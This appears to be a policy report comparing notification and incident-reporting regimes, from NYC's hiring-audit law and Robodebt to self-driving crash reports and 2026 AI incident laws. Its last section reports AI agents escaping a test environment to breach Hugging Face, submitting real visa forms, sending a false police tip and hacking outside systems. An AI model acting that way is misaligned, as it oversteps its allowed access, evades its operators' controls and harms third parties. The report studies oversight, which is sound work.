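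Employers also have good reason to stay silent. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit with poor results would give the plaintiffs evidence. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups without explaining why, though it may have stopped using the tool. Such selective posting fits economic models of voluntary disclosure.

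New York City rarely checked whether employers followed its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set.

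Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to look for violations that nobody has complained about, or to investigate all of the potential violations. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. However, a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when applicants do not know that a tool rejected them and most callers reach the wrong agency.

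Better enforcement would only partly help, because an inspector would still have to examine how each employer weighs its criteria. A simpler rule would require notice whenever software scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the result. Alternatively, the law could require employers that consider their tools exempt to say so publicly, which would give inspectors a list to check.

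The law did change the conduct of at least one employer, which told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the people who replaced the tools may also be biased, and nobody has to audit them.

### Two benefit systems that sent letters

People did receive letters under Robodebt and MiDAS. Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, ran the state's unemployment insurance and searched for fraud. Both compared what people had reported while on benefits with income records from other sources, and could spread a person's income evenly over a long period.

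An Australian who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have A$26,000 of income in the tax office's records for the year. Dividing that by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing and truthfully reported it. The software would then treat the person as having hidden income and owing money. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which people who need benefits for part of a year rarely have. MiDAS did much the same with quarterly wage reports from employers.

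| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2015 to 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015, for fraud findings by software alone |
| First message | Tax records differ from the income you reported | Questions about a suspected false claim, including whether it was intentional |
| What the recipient had to do | Confirm or correct the figures online, at first within 21 days | Answer within 10 days |
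| Result of not replying | A debt based on averaged income, often with a 10 percent fee | A fraud finding, repayment, a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and interest |
| Scale | About 433,000 people and A$1.76 billion in invalid debts | About 40,000 fraud findings |

The Australian totals come from the 2021 Federal Court judgment that approved a class action settlement. The description of MiDAS's questions and penalties comes from a 2019 federal appeals court decision in a suit by Michigan claimants.

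The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against Australian government agencies, reported in 2017 that early letters from Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, left out the dedicated helpline number and did not say that people could ask for more time. Recipients also got little explanation of how the scheme averaged their income, so many could not see why its figure was wrong. To correct it, they needed payslips or bank records that could be several years old. Before the scheme, government staff had often obtained such records directly from employers, and had handled about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the automated scheme started about 20,000 cases a week.

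In Michigan, the questionnaire people received did not explain why the software had flagged them. The agency sent many of its messages to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refund, often after the 30-day deadline to appeal had passed.

### Whether the letters exposed the errors

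The letters helped expose Robodebt's faults. From late 2016 recipients compared their letters online, journalists reported on them, and some recipients appealed. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government corrected that recipient's debt but did not appeal the ruling or change the scheme, and it kept sending letters to others.

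The same thing happened in court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government withdrew her debt before a judge could rule on the method. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, had learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone, and days later it conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was invalid. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

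In Michigan, lawyers who represented claimants noticed the same unexplained accusations in case after case. Claimants and a union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped letting the software make fraud findings on its own that August. The timing suggests the suit had some influence, though federal officials had also raised concerns. In 2017 the agency finished reviewing its earlier fraud findings. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

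In both places, a letter could help get an individual error corrected, but stopping the system took outsiders who compared many cases, and then a lawsuit. An agency that can drop any case it might lose can keep using the system for years. Without the letters, the outsiders would have had even less to compare.

The letters also shifted the burden of proof. An agency that claims a debt or alleges fraud normally has to prove it, but here a mismatch in the data followed by silence was enough. Silence is weak evidence, because people often miss or forget such letters, as they do breach letters. An operator that sends a breach letter or a lender that refuses credit loses nothing if the recipient ignores the notice, but under Robodebt and MiDAS, a recipient who ignored the letter became a debtor. A notice of decision can reduce harm only if there is enough evidence for the decision without the recipient's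 reply.

Michigan's figures are also a reason for caution about human review as a remedy. Findings that involved staff were wrong much less often than fully automated ones, but almost half were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and the staff may have done little more than confirm what the software had flagged.

### What organizations now owe to individuals

Newer laws require both notices of use and notices of decision, with different thresholds and starting dates.

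| Law | Applies from | Notice of use | Notice of decision | Notice of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act | December 2, 2027 for notice of use; see below for explanations | Yes | Explanation on request | No |
| California rules | January 1, 2027 | Yes | Information on request | No |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Yes, but a public posting is enough | Yes, within 30 days of an adverse outcome | No |

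**European Union.** Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires organizations to inform people when they use a high-risk AI system to make or help make decisions about them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right also covers decisions in which a person took part, which the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not.

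The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's duties in July 2026. The duty in Article 26(11) now starts on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, the date that Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives for high-risk duties in general. It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. The amended *Article 113* delays three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since the general date of August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them are among those delayed. Someone who demands an explanation before December 2027 may therefore find that no system yet counts as high-risk.

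California's new rules come under its consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the notice of use must describe which personal information affects the result, what role a person plays, and how to opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a reviewer who can overturn the decision. Hiring tools that assess only a candidate's ability to do the job are also exempt, if they work and do not unlawfully discriminate.

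The rules cover software only when it substantially replaces human decisions. They do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more demanding than New York's, but the business is again the first to apply it, and applicants cannot see whether the reviewer studied their file or just clicked "approve".

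Colorado's legislature replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The new statute drops impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and relies mainly on disclosure (Morrison Foerster, 2026). According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an organization must describe the software's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The person affected can then ask for the data used, correct factual errors and request meaningful human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must first give violators 60 days to fix the problem where a fix is possible.

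Colorado's threshold for coverage is lower than California's. Colorado's law covers software if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even when a person makes the decision. Draft rules from October 2026 add a presumption about when software has such an influence. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks the state to narrow that presumption. But a presumption would address the weakness of New York's law, because an employer would have to show that its tool did not matter instead of deciding that for itself.

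Much about the Colorado notice was still unsettled in late 2026. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes an earlier draft that would have required the notice to give the principal reasons for the outcome and any scores, inferences or missing information behind it. Comments on the rules closed on October 26, and the attorney general must adopt a final version by January 1, 2027. Crenshaw wants companies to have at least another year to comply. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

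These laws probably would not cover another Robodebt or MiDAS. California's rules apply to businesses and leave out public benefits. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes reclaiming benefits, but a program that only divides annual income by 26 may be too simple to count as AI. Colorado's law covers public benefits, and its definition of a covered system requires only computation. However, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as first introduced, excluded activities related to fraud prevention technology, and an agency could argue that such an exclusion covers a search for fraudulent claims.

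### Whether anyone has to admit a fault

None of these laws would require an organization that discovers its system was wrong to notify the people it had already judged. Suppose a New York employer's annual audit shows that its tool selects women at half the rate of men. The employer must post that figure, but it need not write to the women the tool rejected. In Colorado, an organization might reject an applicant in January, send a proper notice, and discover in March that the software had misread hundreds of files. The applicant would learn of the error only by asking for the data or a review, and might have seen no reason to ask after reading the January notice.

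Colorado's 2024 law would have required organizations that discovered discrimination by their systems to report it to the attorney general, though not to the people affected. The legislature repealed that duty along with the rest of the law. The EU likewise requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities.

Outside the laws on automated decisions, the nearest equivalent to a mandatory harm notification is the vehicle recall. US manufacturers must write to owners and offer a free remedy when the manufacturer or the regulator finds a safety defect, including one in software. Owners do not have to prove harm or even have noticed a problem. But recall letters warn owners about a danger that remains, while a rejected applicant who receives a notice has already lost the job.

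Australia and Michigan eventually contacted people to refund money, but only after litigation. A standing duty to notify could have started that process earlier if it had been triggered by an event outside the agency's control, such as a tribunal's finding that a method is unsound. A tribunal made such a finding about Robodebt in March 2017, more than two and a half years before the government stopped using averaged income as its only evidence of a debt.

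## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report crashes to the state since 2014, and a federal reporting requirement has applied nationwide since 2021. These are the longest-running compulsory incident reports about a deployed automated system. They have contributed to recalls, but police, cameras and journalists exposed several of the most serious problems. The number of reports a company files is a poor measure of how safe its vehicles are, and it is unknown whether the reporting requirement has prevented any crashes.

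### What companies must report

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order covers self-driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, which do all the driving. It also covers Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road. The 106 manufacturers and operators named in the order must report a crash if the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

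NHTSA relaxed the rules in June 2025. The current rules in the table come from its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), and the earlier rules come from its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

| Type of crash | Deadline before June 16, 2025 | Deadline since then |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to the hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
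| An air bag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | 5 days for self-driving vehicles; no report for Level 2 |
| Any other crash of a self-driving vehicle | The following month | The following month, but only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |

The reporting period starts when the company receives "notice" of the crash, which can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. Failing to report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

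Every month, NHTSA publishes the reports, including the company, the vehicle model and a description of each crash. Companies can ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the description. Consumer Reports (2026) objects that researchers often need the description to understand a crash, and that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret.

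NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because its staff often did not follow up for several days and most companies contacted the agency directly after a noteworthy crash anyway. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports and the monthly statement that a company had nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that the changes reduced companies' paperwork from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. But without the monthly statement, NHTSA can't tell from silence alone whether a company had no crashes or failed to report one, and a missing notice from a New York employer is similarly ambiguous.

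NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order unchanged and rejected requests to add near misses and miles driven, partly because of the extra work for companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The agency expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. The order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

California's original rules required companies testing self-driving cars to report any collision that caused injury or property damage to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. They also had to report their test miles and disengagements each year. A disengagement is an occasion when the system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The mileage made it possible to calculate rates, which is not possible with the federal reports. However, disengagements are a poor measure of safety because a company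 can reduce them by testing on quiet roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, and waiting longer makes testing more dangerous.

### Crashes the manufacturer does not hear about

A manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car in San Antonio and killed the other car's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stopped car in Philadelphia and killed two people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, found that Ford learned of the first crash from an online forum almost two weeks after it happened. Ford learned of the second about a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Ford then reported both crashes to NHTSA.

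The cars were already sending data to Ford. One program received information from the San Antonio car until six seconds before the impact, but Ford had designed the program to evaluate BlueCruise, and it did not transmit signs of a crash such as an air bag deployment. Ford reported 35 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025. It learned of 16 from the driver or the driver's representative and attributed only two to data from the vehicle, although the driver had reported one of those two, according to its description. Ford's source for 11 others is unknown.

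Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any manufacturer that can monitor its vehicles to identify and report their crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that the definition already covers information from any source. But the definition does not help when a manufacturer receives no information about a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to update a report if it learns more but does not require it to seek more details.

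Manufacturers therefore have an incentive not to collect crash data, as economic models predict. The NTSB (2026) recommends that NHTSA require new vehicles with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer automatically of reportable crashes. Manufacturers could then no longer avoid reporting crashes by not collecting the data.

### From a report to a repair

Some of Waymo's minor collisions show how reports can lead to a recall. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after 22 reports of Waymo cars hitting objects such as gates, chains and parked vehicles, or apparently breaking traffic rules. Waymo had reported some of these incidents under the order. A year later Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles, whose software it had already updated. Police would probably never have recorded a robotaxi hitting a chain, so NHTSA might not have seen the pattern without the reports. But Waymo already knew about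 the crashes it reported and might have fixed the software anyway. The 2025 rules still require companies to report such crashes, however small the damage, because the self-driving car hit something.

Tesla's recall depended less on the order. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in August 2021 because of 11 crashes at emergency scenes since 2018, most of which happened before the order existed. NHTSA then reviewed hundreds of crashes, using crash reports as one of several sources. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards, as CBT News notes. Four months later NHTSA opened a second inquiry because some cars with the new software had crashed. Continued reporting can help a regulator check whether a repair worked.

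The best-known case involves Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its initial reports to NHTSA.

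The DMV said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video for regulators but had internet problems in some meetings, and that employees had failed to mention the dragging. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

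Emergency crews attended the crash, so the authorities would have known about it without a report. The full video, not the written reports, revealed what the car had done. But the duty to report allowed the authorities to punish Cruise for the omission. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and later a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. It also paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services. These sums were small compared with the billions General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension cost Cruise far more, since it could no longer run driverless cars in its home state. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

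Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because fear of penalties discourages frank reports. NHTSA's order is meant to serve both. Cruise's conduct fits this concern, but the company was penalized for an incomplete report. Those penalties give other companies a reason to be more candid once a crash is already known.

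### Dangerous driving without a crash

The order does not require companies to report dangerous driving that does not cause a crash. Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, with no reported collisions. Press coverage of an incident in Atlanta prompted NHTSA to investigate, and Austin's school district supplied further cases from cameras on its buses.

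Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, but the problem apparently continued. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes an inquiry, begun on November 6, 2026, into whether the repair worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the new software. The regulator could check this repair only because others kept recording what the cars did.

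Crash reports can also miss interference with emergency vehicles, because a robotaxi that delays an ambulance may contribute to a death without hitting anything. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head saw a "clear pattern" of such interference by self-driving cars. NHTSA can still investigate these cases, but it has to find them through complaints, fire departments and the press. The federal government is also developing rules on how automated vehicles must behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

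### Why the safer fleet may file more reports

The number of reports depends on how far a fleet drives, how often it crashes and how many of its crashes the company detects. Suppose two fleets have the same reporting threshold. Fleet A consists of robotaxis that constantly send data to their operator, while Fleet B consists of privately owned cars that send little.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
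| Miles driven with the system on | 20 million | 5 million |
| Reportable crashes | 40 | 20 |
| Crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Share of crashes the company detects | 100% | 40% |
| Reports filed | 40 | 8 |
| Reports per million miles | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Fleet A is twice as safe per mile but files five times as many reports. Dividing by miles driven does not correct the ranking, because Fleet B misses most of its crashes. A fair comparison would also need to estimate the missed crashes, or count only crashes that neither company could overlook.

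The reporting thresholds also differ: a robotaxi operator must report a scrape against a post, but a manufacturer does not have to report the same scrape by a car using a Level 2 system. The type of driving affects crash rates as well, since a car is less likely to hit a pedestrian in a mile on an empty freeway than in a mile downtown.

NHTSA acknowledges that it did not design the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. Its settlement with Cruise, for example, required the company to report its miles. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers report the miles their vehicles drive with automation on. It closed that recommendation in 2026 and classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Without mileage data, a ranking of companies by number of reports may mostly reflect their size and how well they monitor their vehicles.

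### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers.

The results depend on Waymo's estimate of how often human drivers would crash on similar roads, but that estimate would have to be five times too high to account for an 80 percent reduction. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report its own, so a comparison that ignored this would make Waymo look worse than it is. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do is therefore strong, although it does not apply to other companies' vehicles.

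A good average can hide failures in unusual situations. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said three had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

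Days later Waymo issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. Waymo had no reports of collisions or injuries from the freeway problem and was still developing a repair for it. The freeway problem would not have appeared in the crash statistics, and the federal order did not require Waymo to report it.

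### Whether reporting made the vehicles safer

A fall in crash rates while companies have to report crashes would not show that reporting caused it. Waymo has also collected more data, improved its software and chosen where to operate, and it would have had commercial reasons to do all of this without the order. The federal reporting requirement began for all the named companies at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar US companies without it.

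Researchers could compare how insurance claims per mile changed after 2021 for cars with and without Level 2 systems. The order covers crashes with the system on, so it should have little effect on otherwise identical cars without one. Data for such a comparison exist. The NTSB cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that compared Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to similar cars without it and found no lower crash rate. That study did not examine reporting, and Level 2 systems may have improved after 2021 for reasons unrelated to the order.

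The planned regulation offers a better opportunity to test the effect of mandatory reporting. NHTSA could require companies to report dangerous driving that does not result in a crash, adding one type of event at a time in random order. For example, companies might have to report passing stopped school buses in the first year, blocking emergency vehicles in the second and entering closed lanes in the third. Researchers could then test whether each type of event became less frequent after reporting became mandatory, compared with the types that companies did not yet have to report.

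Each company would be compared with itself, so differences between companies in size and quality would matter less. The researchers would have to count events using bus cameras, fire department logs and police records, because the companies would report more events as soon as the duty began. They would also need many event types, because one unrelated software update could determine the result if there were only three. If a company responded to the first duty by making its vehicles drive more cautiously in general, all types of events would become less frequent and the comparison would understate the benefit.

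## Reports of AI incidents to governments

Car companies send US regulators thousands of crash reports a year. Developers of the most capable AI models also have to report some incidents to governments, but few events are serious enough to qualify. In 2026, several AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into outside computer systems. None of these break-ins clearly required a report under California's law. The public learned of them from the developers' voluntary disclosures, the organizations the agents attacked, journalists and government testers. The cases show gaps in the laws, but not whether a duty to report makes developers more careful.

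### What the laws require

The EU has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and another for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Sidhu and colleagues give the legal definitions the table is based on.

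| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | Same definition; nonbinding guidance adds cybersecurity breaches | "Critical safety incident" | Same as California |
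| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authorities | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Publication | Not required | Not required | Anonymized yearly summary | Yearly report by the office |
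| Maximum penalty | Set by each member state | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems was due to start in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The July 2026 amendments apparently kept that date, because the duty is in Article 73, outside the sections that the EU postponed. But the EU postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone software, so the duty seems not to apply to any such software before then. The duty for general-purpose models is already in force, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce it since August 2, 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under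 human direction’*.

Three of California's four triggers require that harm has already happened. They are death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth trigger, a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, can apply before anyone is harmed. An earlier version of the RAISE Act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition.

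Neither California's law nor the EU's requires developers to report near misses in general or to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, take both points from an earlier comparison of the two laws. If a faulty agent costs 50,000 people $200 each, the total loss is $10 million, but each loss may be too small to trigger a report.

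The EU can impose much larger fines than California. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of up to €300 million. California's law is aimed mainly at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). For those companies, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

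Older laws fill few of the gaps. Merken and Scarcella explain that public companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, and that state breach laws apply if personal data are exposed. But Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data. A developer that sees alarming behavior in a test may therefore have no clear duty to tell anyone. Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline from the beginning of 2027, but its definition is essentially the same as California's. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a bill on frontier AI oversight and reporting that a bipartisan group in Congress introduced in July 2026.

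### Demands and advice from Washington

The White House has tried to get reports without a law. In October 2026, its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

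A week after the demand, three federal agencies published ten practices that are explicitly voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI and defines two kinds of event:

- An **SI control incident** occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed.
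- An **SI control near-miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Neither definition requires harm, or even any effect outside the company. An agent that gets around its restrictions but is stopped before it reaches another company's network has still caused a control incident, although most safety researchers would call that a near miss. The practices therefore cover many events that the state laws leave out. They also exclude some harmful events. If an agent does serious damage by following a hacker's hidden instructions, the event is not a control incident because the agent is not the primary cause.

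The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also advise developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them, and to work with independent auditors.

By mid-November the task force had switched from threats to leniency and was advising federal agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report critical incidents for at least 12 months, because the usual standards for regulatory action could discourage companies from sharing information. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* attributes the account to an administration official. Within six weeks, developers had heard that reporting was compulsory, that it was voluntary, and that it might protect them from penalties, so it would be hard to tell which message had caused any change in reporting.

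### Three incidents from 2026

The best-documented case began with an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills. Agents built on two OpenAI models, one unreleased, escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the dates on which the two companies disclosed the incident.

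Anthropic's incidents were less dramatic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications, and the department processed none of them. In a separate incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

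| | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July | One in May, 19 in August | July |
| When the developer told those affected or the public | July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack | State Department on October 8; public report on October 9 | Police in early October |
| Duty to report | Below California's threshold; disputed in the EU | No clear duty | No clear duty |
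| What the developer did next | Notified the EU, published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation | Told the White House task force that the activity had stopped | Disclosed it along with other unintended actions |

These responses are mainly disclosures, which outsiders can verify more easily than changes in how a company tests its models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI policy research organization GovAI, finds that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

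California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Because nobody died or was injured, only the deception trigger could plausibly have applied. That trigger requires evidence that the model deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk, and a break-in at another company is not enough to show this.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the same event to the EU. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that it did, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the law. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably did not meet the definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death or injury and no serious harm to property or infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.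 Some lawyers also argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers a developer's internal tests.

OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as Constantin describes it, reports that the office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. So even a disputed duty gave the office standing to ask for more information than the companies had volunteered.

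### Late detection and late notice

Two other incidents show how long notice can take without a firm deadline. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

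A 15-day deadline would have roughly halved the delay in Australia, and a 72-hour deadline would have cut it by about nine-tenths. Neither would have led to the Philadelphia police being notified much sooner, because Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip and then notified the department within a week or two. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the time before discovery, and a developer that monitors its agents poorly can still fully comply with it.

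Automated monitoring will not catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. But outsiders can report an agent's behavior only if they recognize that an agent is responsible. The Philadelphia police had the July tip but presumably could not tell that an AI model had written it. The State Department had the visa applications for weeks before Anthropic explained them.

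A rule for AI could be modeled on the scheduled tests that US water utilities must carry out. It would require developers to search their agents' logs at regular intervals for contact with outside systems, and to keep a record of each search. Auditors could then check whether a developer that reported nothing had searched its logs.

### What GovAI proposes

GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip. The second column relates each recommendation to the year's events.

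| Recommendation | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires them in general |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's incidents happened in tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI allowed an outside investigation but did not have to |
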